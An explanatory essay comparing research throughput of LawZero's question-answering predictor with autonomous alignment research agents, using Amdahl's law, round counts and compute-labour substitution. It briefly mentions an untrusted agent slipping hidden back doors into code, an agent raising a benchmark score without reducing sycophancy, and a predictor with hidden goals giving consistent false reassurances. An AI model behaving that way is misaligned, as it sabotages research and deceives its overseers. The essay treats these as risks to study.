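# How fast alignment research could go with question-answering predictors and with autonomous research agents

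## What is being compared, and why does speed matter?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people. The field is young and has few experts, and several plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI to speed up the research. These plans use two kinds of AI helper. A predictor answers questions with probabilities, and people do the rest of the research. A research agent takes a goal, writes code, runs experiments and tries again on its own. One could deliver much more research per month than the other, and a developer who wants the safer helper may have to accept the slower one.

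Suppose a researcher with a question-answering predictor wants to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of some language models to tell users what they want to hear. She suspects that a few thousand extra training examples, in which a model politely corrects a mistaken user, would help. She gives the predictor the statement "Training this model on these examples will halve its sycophancy score and leave its mathematics score unchanged," and it returns a probability of 0.3. She tries a different mix of examples, gets 0.55, and settles on that. Then she writes and debugs the training code, waits for a free processor, watches the run, and reads a couple of hundred of the retrained model's replies to check whether the new score reflects a real change in behavior. If something looks odd, she asks the predictor about it.

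If she has an agent instead, she writes a paragraph with the goal, the test and a limit on computing costs, then goes home. The agent picks a mix of examples, writes and debugs the code, launches the run, reads the score and picks another mix, repeating this all weekend. On Monday she has forty results to look through, and she needs to rule out the possibility that the agent improved the score without making the model any less sycophantic.

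Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, reported something close to the second version in August 2026. It had Claude autonomously train other models to improve their results on public benchmarks for alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy. Nobody can yet run the first version with the predictor its designers have in mind.

### The predictor

Those designers work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded in Montreal in 2025. They call the whole design Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the design's central component.

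In that definition, a predictor is a function that takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns Q(y|x), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. The statement must be either true or false, so "Red is the best color" does not qualify, but a statement that a certain person prefers red does.

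Q's target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would hold given a prior P₀ and a fixed dataset Dₙ of *n* observations. The prior spreads belief over possible causal explanations of the world and favours the shorter ones. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for interesting questions, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The network can answer in one pass, or it can average over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. If the question is about a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might supply a proof sketch, and the network would estimate how likely each step is to hold.

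The predictor's training data differs from a chatbot's. The dataset presents measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, a Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a true record of what the Society said, and the predictor has to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true. LawZero hopes that a system trained this way can learn from human writing without learning to imitate the people who wrote it, including their goals and deceptions.

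The predictor also differs from agents in what its training rewards. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the outcomes it brings about. The predictor's training scores only how well its probabilities fit the fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers on the world do not feed back into the run. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. If someone acts on an answer and collects new data, the data can join a larger dataset for a later training run, but the current predictor does not change.

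The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so the same question gets the same answer whenever it is asked. If the researcher with the sycophancy experiment wants Tuesday's answers to take into account what she learned from Monday's run, she has to write it into the context.

All these restrictions are meant to make the answers trustworthy. The 2026 paper proves that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines if C is finite, so the safety argument depends mainly on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because a serious harm would take many false reassurances, consistent with one another, over many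 queries. Such patterns should be rare by chance, and the training contains no signal that favours them. This argument is plausible but informal, and its proponents acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The theorem also covers only hidden goals inside the predictor, not honest mistakes, human misuse or any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor.

Nobody has built the full design at frontier scale, so any figure for how much it would speed up research is a projection. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that sorts the dataset into facts and records of speech, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026,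 LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and use them first as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's next action could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says it also expects Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and speed up discovery in several fields, including AI safety.

### The research agent

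A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to do next. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. A research agent has a good deal of all three. It has knowledge of machine learning, access to a computer and a budget, and a result to work towards. The predictor is also intelligent, but its designers try to remove its goals altogether and limit its affordances to returning a number.

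The argument that question-answering predictors are safe depends mostly on their lack of goals. The worry that they would slow research arises mostly because they also lack the means to act, so a person has to do things like start training runs for them.

Research agents already exist, so people can measure how fast they work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a group of agents to work on the open alignment problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Anthropic calls such agents automated alignment researchers, or AARs. Methods were scored by how much of a performance gap they recovered, where zero means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and one means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. By Anthropic's account, two of its researchers spent seven days on four of the most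 promising existing methods and reached 0.23. After five further days the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. How far that result carries over to other problems is debatable, but it includes a measured time and cost, and nothing comparable exists for the predictor.

### The research cycle and its throughput

A comparison also needs an agreed description of the work. The research organisation Epoch AI has drafted one for frontier AI companies. Its _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), named after a US database of occupations, splits the research cycle into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The phases contain more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and the ratings quite subjective, but the phases are uncontroversial. AI researchers interviewed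 by Epoch AI described their work in much the same way, as a feedback loop of hypothesis, experiments and results.

In the sycophancy experiment, deciding means choosing to spend the week on sycophancy rather than deception, and to try extra training examples. Designing means fixing the details: which model, which comparison, which test, and what result would count against the idea. The researcher then builds the experiment by preparing the examples and writing and debugging the code. Running it, as Epoch AI defines that stage, includes a lot of labour, such as spotting and fixing training runs that are going wrong and keeping the hardware busy. In the analysis, she judges whether the effect is real. Finally, she writes up the work so that others can check and use it, and the result informs the next decision.

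A predictor can inform several of these phases, including the choice of experiment, but a person still has to carry out all six. An agent can in principle carry out all of them.

The six phases suit experimental research, but some alignment research isn't experimental. In an essay on automating the field, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual work, which people can evaluate mostly by thinking about it. Conceptual work involves little building or running of experiments, so an agent's ability to do both should matter less.

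What the comparison turns on is research throughput: the number of sound, usable research results per unit of calendar time. Other quantities are easier to count and easy to confuse with it. Call one pass through the cycle, from choosing a question to analysing the answer, a round. If each round takes time *T*, if *N* rounds run in parallel, and if a fraction *p* of them end in a result that holds up, then

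throughput = N × p / T.

Suppose a researcher working alone takes two weeks per round and gets a sound result from one round in three, or about 0.7 sound results a month. Ten agents that each take two days per round complete 150 rounds a month. If only one round in fifty gives a sound result, the agents produce three a month, roughly four times as many as the researcher.

But someone has to find those three sound results among the 150 write-ups. At half a day per write-up, a person with twenty working days can check forty and will find 0.8 sound results on average. The agents' rounds take a seventh as long as the researcher's, and ten agents are working, yet the throughput of sound results has barely changed. These numbers are made up, and better agents or quicker checks would change them a great deal, but the example shows why short rounds and a large output don't guarantee faster research.

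Anthropic's agents did 800 hours of research in five days, or 120 hours of clock time, so on average between six and seven were working at any moment. Running agents in parallel is a good way to try many variations on a method. But when one experiment depends on the result of another, running extra copies of the first doesn't let the second start any sooner, so the speed of the research depends on how long each round takes.

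### Using AI to make AI safe

The speed of alignment research matters more because the rest of AI development is also advancing. Carlsmith describes the danger as a race between feedback loops. AI systems may soon do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. If making those systems safe still depends on people, who are slower and scarcer, safety will fall behind unless it needs very little labour or developers hold back. Wen and colleagues say they already have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them.

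Carlsmith proposes first building AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at the level of the best human experts, then using it to work out how to build something more capable. He calls this AI an "alignment MVP", a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike that borrows "minimum viable product" from the software business. It should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), and using it to get there should be much faster than relying on human labour alone. People could supervise the work without limiting its speed if they evaluated it as it came out and stepped in only when they found a problem. One of the failures Carlsmith lists is having such an AI and still running out of time.

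Bengio and LawZero have a similar plan with a different helper. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help human scientists find out whether and how anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe. They would not give this job to an agent that nobody has reason to trust, because it might propose code with hidden back doors that serve its own ends. Such sabotage would also reduce the throughput of sound research, however fast the agent worked. Their long-term design would train a predictor from scratch, but in case there is little time, they also propose adapting existing models into guardrails that offer weaker assurances sooner.

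A question-answering predictor, though, does only part of the thinking that Carlsmith's definition requires, and the speed of the research still depends on the people using it. Bengio and colleagues propose the predictor because it should be easier to trust than an agent. The objection is that research done this way may be too slow to finish before someone builds the unsafe systems the predictor was meant to prevent.

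## Where does the time go in a research project?

How much an AI speeds up research depends on which parts of the work it takes over and how long those parts took before. A researcher with a predictor still does the execution herself. A colleague whose agent does all of the execution can't get far ahead of her if execution takes up a tenth of her month, but could get very far ahead if it takes up nine tenths.

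Time in a research project can be measured as researchers' labour or as calendar time. A bug that takes a researcher three days to find adds three days to both. A three-day training run adds almost no labour, because she can work on something else in the meantime, but the result still arrives three days later. Research throughput depends on calendar time, so both delays matter. Most of the evidence on how researchers spend their time covers only their labour.

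### Epoch AI's interviews

The usual starting point is *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an Epoch AI study based on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. They described their working days and predicted which tasks AI would take over. Four had worked on large language models at frontier companies or on leading open-source ones. The others worked on algorithms, improving models after their main training, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Only interpretability is a typical alignment topic, so the interviews are mostly about AI research in general.

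Six of the eight stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but from their descriptions these steps take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One said that a fairly complex training method would probably need five rounds of debugging. Another spent part of the working day just filling in a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs. The senior people spent less time on engineering, mainly because they managed others who did it.

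Owen asked researchers what would change if an AI agent could do certain tasks alone. One task was to take an existing language model, replace its attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to the others) with a sparser version, retrain it and report the results. A researcher who had spent at least a month on this kind of work said that such an agent would automate work that takes up 60% of their time. Five of the eight researchers broadly agreed that the saving would be large. The other three were closer to the view of a colleague who expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Saving three days in a four-month project would cut the time by less than 4%.

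Each speaker could be right about their own work. The sceptic thought the attention task was simple, and said the really hard bugs are those where the code runs without an error but produces wrong results. The size of the experiments also matters. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate job, while those involved in large training runs described it as a major challenge.

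Another participant put debugging at about 70% of coding time, if everything after the code first fails counts as debugging. For someone who codes half the week, that would be 35% of their total working time. This estimate overlaps with the 60% figure, since an agent that implements experiments has to debug them.

Owen calls such estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests that the next step should be to measure time use by recording researchers' screens.

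### Newer evidence, and why the shares are uncertain

These interviews took place before coding agents were in wide use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that by early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive had written that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. The 2024 shares are therefore probably out of date, and there are few good replacements.

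Epoch AI's 2026 list of more than sixty research tasks helps with part of the problem. Its ratings describe how much of a task AI can do. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large chunks, and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The list also uses much narrower categories than "coding" or "running experiments". For instance, it separates monitoring a training run from keeping the hardware healthy. It divides tasks that require research taste especially carefully, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it.

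But the ratings measure how far AI automates each task, not how many hours the task takes. If AI fully automated fifty of the sixty tasks and the other ten filled most of the week, researchers would gain little. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers task by task, or sorting companies' internal AI usage logs by task, which would help estimate how much time each task takes.

Chan and colleagues propose directly measuring how researchers spend their hours. Software would track what a researcher does on screen and sort it into eleven activities. Eight are ordinary research work, such as writing code, monitoring experiments, reading papers and attending meetings. Three involve dealing with AI: giving it instructions, reviewing what it produces and debugging it. Companies would then report, over time, the average share of hours spent on each activity. A large shift from ordinary research work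 to dealing with AI would be strong evidence of automation.

Chan and colleagues also note that the software would not record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and that it may be hard to combine figures for people with different skills or problems. They add that the shares could change only because a company has changed its priorities. When they made the proposal, someone still had to write the software and deal with the privacy concerns of the people it would monitor.

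The closest thing to a current dataset is a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how they divided their working time between activities and how much they used AI for each. METR didn't have the capacity to analyse the answers about time, so the survey has not yet shown what share of time each activity takes.

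Even if it had, the time shares would need careful handling, because impossible allocations were by far the most common sign of bad data in the survey. METR flagged people whose shares added up to at least 150% even when it took the lowest figure each answer allowed. Errors like these also make a single person's estimate, such as "60% of my time", weak evidence. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

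How a survey defines an activity affects the results at least as much as respondents' honesty or memory. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which reviews figures for software developers, reports that active coding takes up about 11–16% of working time in surveys with detailed lists of activities. When coding also includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising existing code without changing what it does), the share rises above 60%, even though the developers could be doing identical work.

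Researchers find it hardest to separate planning from execution. Someone building a prototype may get a strange result, guess at the cause, and devise a small experiment to test the guess. This can reasonably be called debugging, but it is also a complete research cycle inside a larger one. Owen says that for this sort of reason it is unclear how to quantify planning time at all. The claim that "hypotheses are quick" may partly mean that researchers do much of their hypothesising while nominally writing code.

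The shares of time also change as soon as AI takes over part of the work. Suppose a two-week round has ten working days, with five spent building the experiment and two running it. If an agent cuts the building to half a day, the round takes five and a half days, and the run's share rises from 20% to 36% though it still takes two days.

METR has recorded a shift of this kind among programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labelled screen recordings of work on 74 programming tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, reviewing the AI's output and waiting for it to finish. They were also idle somewhat more often.

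Having AI write the code doesn't necessarily eliminate the engineering work, either. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down the human time spent on a ten-day education project in which AI models wrote multiple-choice questions and much of the code. Of about 80 hours of human work, more than half (42 hours) went on building and operating the pipeline of programs. Framing the problem took 8 hours, and checking and interpreting the results took another 8. These are approximate figures from a single project.

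When an agent runs the whole loop, it can spend most of the elapsed time waiting for machines. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave research agents eight processors and 16 or 24 hours to improve a small language model and, on some tasks, the software around it. In the runs with usable records, waiting for training and grading took between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time. On a mathematics task, the range was 76% to 91%. The true shares are probably higher, because another 36% of the time in the 35% run was unaccounted for and some training time was recorded under other headings.

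These tests covered AI capability research with a fixed deadline, so an agent with spare hours had good reason to use them for more training. Still, the results contrast clearly with 2024, when the people Owen interviewed complained mostly about writing and fixing code. For agents that can do this quickly, the slow part of execution is running the computation, which faster coding doesn't shorten.

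### How alignment research differs

No study has measured how alignment researchers in particular spend their time, so any estimate has to start from the kind of work they do. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research by how people can evaluate the work, not by how long it takes. The easiest to evaluate is what he calls "number go up" research, where success means a better score. In most empirical research, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can settle many disagreements with another experiment. People can't test conceptual research this way when they need to judge it.

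The distinction is relevant to time use because checking a claim by experiment means that somebody has to build and run the experiment.

A training study, such as the attempt to reduce sycophancy with extra examples, is close to what the people in the 2024 interviews do. Execution takes perhaps half to three quarters of the labour when people do it by hand. The 60% estimate from the interviews and the 42 hours out of 80 in the education project both fit this range, although neither comes from alignment research. The time spent checking whether a better score is real lowers execution's share.

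Interpretability is harder to classify, and one researcher's forecasts for the field changed within two months. The researcher's forum post, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, describes a project on parameter decomposition, which tries to break a network's weights into simpler parts. The team would train small "toy" models with many different settings, study the figures, and think about what might be going wrong. Then it would try more settings or change the training method, and start again. With more than twenty possible variations on the method, this loop took up most of the team's time.

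The author considered the project more conceptual than most safety research and still believed that the field depends above all on good ideas, but had underestimated how much time people spend getting feedback on their ideas. The author estimated that six to twelve months of better tools, without better AI models, could make the work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. To do that, the tools would have to cut the time each result took by at least two thirds.

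Two months later the author cut the estimated speedup to 1.5–2 times, which implies a time saving of only a third to a half. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the measurements were less clear, so it made sense to think harder about which variation to try. More of the team's time was going on thinking and waiting, and less on chores that software could take over. Execution could still have taken up a larger share of the project than the time saving suggests, because it includes long training runs, which better tools don't shorten.

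This is one person's forecast about one project. A commenter on the post agreed that researchers spend a ridiculous amount of time on menial work, but doubted that it would be easy to automate, and had gained more from improving their own research setup than they expected to gain from agents. The correction is probably the most useful part of the post. The author said the first estimate generalised too far from the previous 6–12 months of work, and anyone who asks researchers how they spend their time is likely to run into the same problem.

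Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include identifying ways that AI could become dangerous, setting out the argument that a system is safe, and developing the original proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. Researchers doing this work spend their time reading, thinking, writing and arguing. Carlsmith points out that feedback doesn't have to wait for real-world experiments, which might make conceptual work easier to automate than empirical research, although conceptual work is harder to judge.

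Mathematical work also needs few experiments, but not all of it is insight. Once a mathematician has the idea for a proof, someone still has to work out and check each step, which can be long and tedious. Unlike with philosophical arguments, people are fairly good at agreeing on whether a proof is correct.

Projects can also change type as AI develops. Early proposals about debate and deceptive AI were conceptual because nobody had models good enough to test them on, and researchers have since turned several into experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP will require mainly empirical work of the kind people already do. If he is right, the research the field needs soonest also involves the most execution, so an agent's advantage over a predictor should be largest there. If the field needs a major conceptual advance first, that advantage will be smaller.

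### Does a quick step matter less?

Ideas take up little of a project's time, but the researchers interviewed still thought they mattered. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports this under the heading "Hypotheses are fast, implementation is time-consuming; both are crucial". One participant said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too.

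A step's share of the time limits how much anyone can gain by doing it faster, but not how much they can gain by doing it better. A researcher who needs two weeks per round and gets a sound result from one round in three would double her throughput if an agent halved the length of each round. Her throughput would also nearly double if she spent an extra afternoon per round choosing her experiments and two rounds in three then succeeded, even though choosing would still take only a small part of the two weeks.

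An experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, gives a sense of how much a bad choice of idea can hurt a project. They randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers in language processing one research idea to carry out. Some of the ideas came from human experts and the rest from a language model. The researchers wrote up their projects as short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas had come from. Because the assignment was random, the better researchers could not pick the better ideas.

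According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI's ideas took an average of 94 hours each to carry out, and the human ones took 113. Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, giving them an average score of 6.00 against 4.83. Afterward, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78. That final gap wasn't statistically significant, but the average score had fallen by 1.87 points for the AI's ideas and only 0.05 for the human ones.

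The ideas date from 2024, so we can't use the result to judge how good today's models are at coming up with ideas. It is still evidence of how much work it takes to find out whether ideas are good. Experts misjudged a whole group of ideas when they could only read them, and correcting the mistake took more than two weeks of full-time work per idea.

More hours don't reliably make up for worse choices in automated research either. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the agent built on Qwen-3.8-Max spent about nine more hours across five tasks than the one built on Kimi-K3, but scored lower on four of them. Each agent had only one run per task, so luck may explain some of this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) recommends leaving some of the important choices to people, who would pick or build the tests for a problem while agents search for methods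 that do well on them.

Researchers might also have fewer good ideas if they stopped doing the execution themselves. Two of the eight researchers Owen interviewed said they need to know the details of an implementation to understand its results. One argued that in really new work, writing the code yourself is how you notice all the decisions you are making, which you need to keep track of in case something goes wrong. A researcher who only reads an agent's summary saves time but may lose some of the understanding that would have led to the next hypothesis. A researcher using a predictor would keep that understanding because they would still have to write the code.

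However, fast execution can partly make up for poor judgment. When a run takes less than an hour, as it did for the interpretability team's toy models, trying twenty variations to see which ones work does little harm. But twenty poor guesses take nearly five months if each run takes a week and the next choice depends on the last result.

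## How do time shares turn into a speed-up?

Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and an AI helper makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. The accelerated share now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help little when part of a program has to run in sequence. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, with human judgement as the sequential part.

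As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If having ideas takes 10% of a project, a helper that supplied every idea instantly would make the project 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast. If execution takes 60%, instant execution would make it 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. This difference is the simplest argument for preferring an agent to a predictor. But even a perfect coding agent would fall far short of a tenfold speed-up while people still do the other 40%.

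Most of the gain comes from the first few-fold increase in execution speed. With *p* at 60%, executing five times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.9, and twenty times as fast gives 2.3. When the share is small, extra speed adds very little. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a tool that does 20% of the work twenty times as fast. The whole job becomes 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool would only raise that to 1.25.

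The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. In real projects they overlap, and faster coding saves no time if the code would have had to wait for a reviewer or a shared machine anyway.

It also assumes that *p* stays constant. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about this. Some expected the tasks AI can't do to limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. Others expected AI to take over those tasks too. A third possibility was that people would keep finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do.

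For a predictor, though, the formula's biggest omission is better decisions, which can reduce the number of experiments a researcher needs. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, excellent choices can partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but the slowest step still limits the whole. To see how much time good choices could save, we have to count the rounds of experiments.

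### Counting rounds

A project usually takes several rounds, so

total time = number of rounds × (design + build + run + analysis + write-up and human review).

A helper can shorten a round, make some rounds unnecessary, or run several at once. Amdahl's law covers only the first of these.

The researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy might need ten rounds of ten days each. In each round she would spend 1 day on design, 4 on building and debugging, 2 waiting for the run, 2 on analysis and 1 writing up. Without help, she would finish in 100 days. All these numbers are assumptions.

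A predictor might let her settle the design in half a day, because she can compare options by asking it about them. It might also cut building to 3 days by helping her find bugs, and analysis to 1 day by showing her which explanations of a result are likely. The run and the write-up take as long as before. Each round now takes 7.5 days and the project takes 75. If the predictor's forecasts also let her skip four experiments she would have learned little from, she finishes in 45 days.

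An agent cuts building, analysis and writing to 0.2 days each. If the researcher still spends a day designing every round and a day reviewing it, a round takes 4.6 days and the project takes 46 days. If she leaves the agent to work alone, a round takes 2.5 days, almost all of it running time, and she spends 5 days at the end reviewing the work and writing it up.

| Helper | Days per round | Rounds | Days at the end | Total days | Speed-up |
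|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Predictor | 7.5 | 10 | 0 | 75 | 1.3 |
| Predictor, four rounds removed | 7.5 | 6 | 0 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Agent, human design and review every round | 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Agent left alone | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Agent left alone, four rounds removed | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

The supervised agent cuts seven days of work per round to 0.6, but the round only gets about twice as fast because it still takes two days of the researcher's time and two days of run time.

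The predictor keeps up with the supervised agent only by removing rounds. If it removed three instead of four, the researcher would need 52.5 days and the agent would be faster. Testing is needed to find out whether forecasts are good enough to replace four experiments in ten.

### What would reverse the ranking

If the predictor and the autonomous agent need the same number of rounds, the agent is faster on any project longer than one round. The predictor is faster only if the agent needs more rounds, more checking or more repeats.

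An agent with poor judgement might try many things that a person would have rejected, but each round takes only 2.5 days, so it can waste some. With 16 rounds it would take 45 days, as long as with the predictor that removed four rounds, and with 28 it would take 75.

The five days of review are probably the most generous assumption in the table. If she needed 20 days to convince herself that the result was real, the agent's total would also rise to 45. Liang argues that checking grows in proportion to the amount of output unless people can verify it automatically, so a hundred rounds of the agent's work instead of ten could take fifty days to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that human review became a new bottleneck as the company's engineers began to push more code. Even with five days of review, if one in three of the agent's projects proved unsound and had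 to start again, the average would be 45 days per sound project.

The length of each run can also reverse the ranking. If a run takes 20 days instead of 2, the agent left alone needs 210 days for its ten rounds, while the researcher with the predictor needs 153 for her six. In this example, she overtakes the agent once runs last longer than about six days, because skipping a slow experiment saves more time than coding it quickly.

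*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which agents ran experiments to improve production systems. On one system, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours. The agents did not weigh what they were likely to learn from a run against how much computing it would use. A good forecast of the result would help a person or an agent weigh the two.

An agent that chose as well as the researcher would need only six rounds and would regain the lead. With 20-day runs, it would finish in 128 days against her 153. That is 1.2 times as fast, compared with 2.25 times when runs take two days. The agent would save 25 days however long the runs are, but those days are a smaller share of a longer project.

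### Running time and computing power

Ten two-day runs in sequence take 20 days. No helper that needs all ten can finish sooner, even if it does everything else instantly.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a project of this sequential kind, in which a single agent redesigned an image-recognition model on a shared computing cluster. The agent submitted one experiment at a time and got control back only when the job had finished. It tried about 100 ideas over ten weeks. The median substantive run took about two and a half hours and the longest took about six days, and thinking or coding faster would not have shortened any of them. If waiting for runs took up 90% of such a project, even an agent that thought and coded instantly would make it only 1.11 times as fast.

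One of the agent's earliest ideas produced roughly 80% of the total accuracy gain on a small benchmark. Anyone who could have predicted which later ideas would add little could have skipped many of the runs, though that is easy to see in hindsight.

The same limit came up in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which the research organisation Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine an extreme case. In this case, AI replaces each employee with thirty copies that think thirty times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour, while computing power for experiments grows only as fast as before. The respondents guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

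By Amdahl's law, the guess of a twofold speed-up implies that the extra labour can't speed up half of the process, and the guess of a twentyfold speed-up implies that it can't speed up 5%. The researchers disagreed just as widely about individual projects. One thought that a large project would go 50% faster. Another thought that an eight-month project would take three or four weeks, and possibly only days. Much of the disagreement was about how well clever researchers could manage with less computing. Estimates of the gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold.

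Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is above 1, enough extra research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1, progress hits a ceiling if compute stays fixed. At 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute. The usual formula for the research effort F that a company gets from compute K and labour L is

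F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with 1 − γ as the accelerated share. So the law is one case among many. Its steps are fixed, whereas a higher σ means that researchers can rearrange the work so that it needs less compute. In the model of rounds, they would do that by skipping experiments or making them smaller.

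Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one model they got 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. In another they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't substitute for compute at all.

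The first model counts raw computing, which became far cheaper relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on it. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the largest AI models a company could afford. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips improved. Which model fits better depends on whether researchers need experiments at nearly full size or can learn what they want from small ones.

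The data are too limited to show which value of σ is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, that about 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the decade.

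Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the newer paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. As far as the public record shows, no company has done either.

In the 2025 post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates how much unlimited research labour could speed up progress without extra compute. If labour and compute are weighted equally, progress could be at most twice as fast when ρ is −1, about 6 times as fast at −0.4, and 32 times as fast at −0.2. One estimate for US manufacturing is about −0.4. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, because researchers can stop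 unpromising runs early, design better experiments and extrapolate from small models, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent options.

A commenter on the post objected that the formula gives absurd answers unless labour and compute happen to be in balance today. A company with today's chips and one slow employee could use it to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed it up only about fourfold. In another discussion, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a participant pointed out that researchers' computing power had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which makes it hard to believe in a narrow range where both inputs matter. Someone replied that the real bottleneck was the number of near-frontier experiments, which hadn't grown, so this disagreement is also about which of the two models to use.

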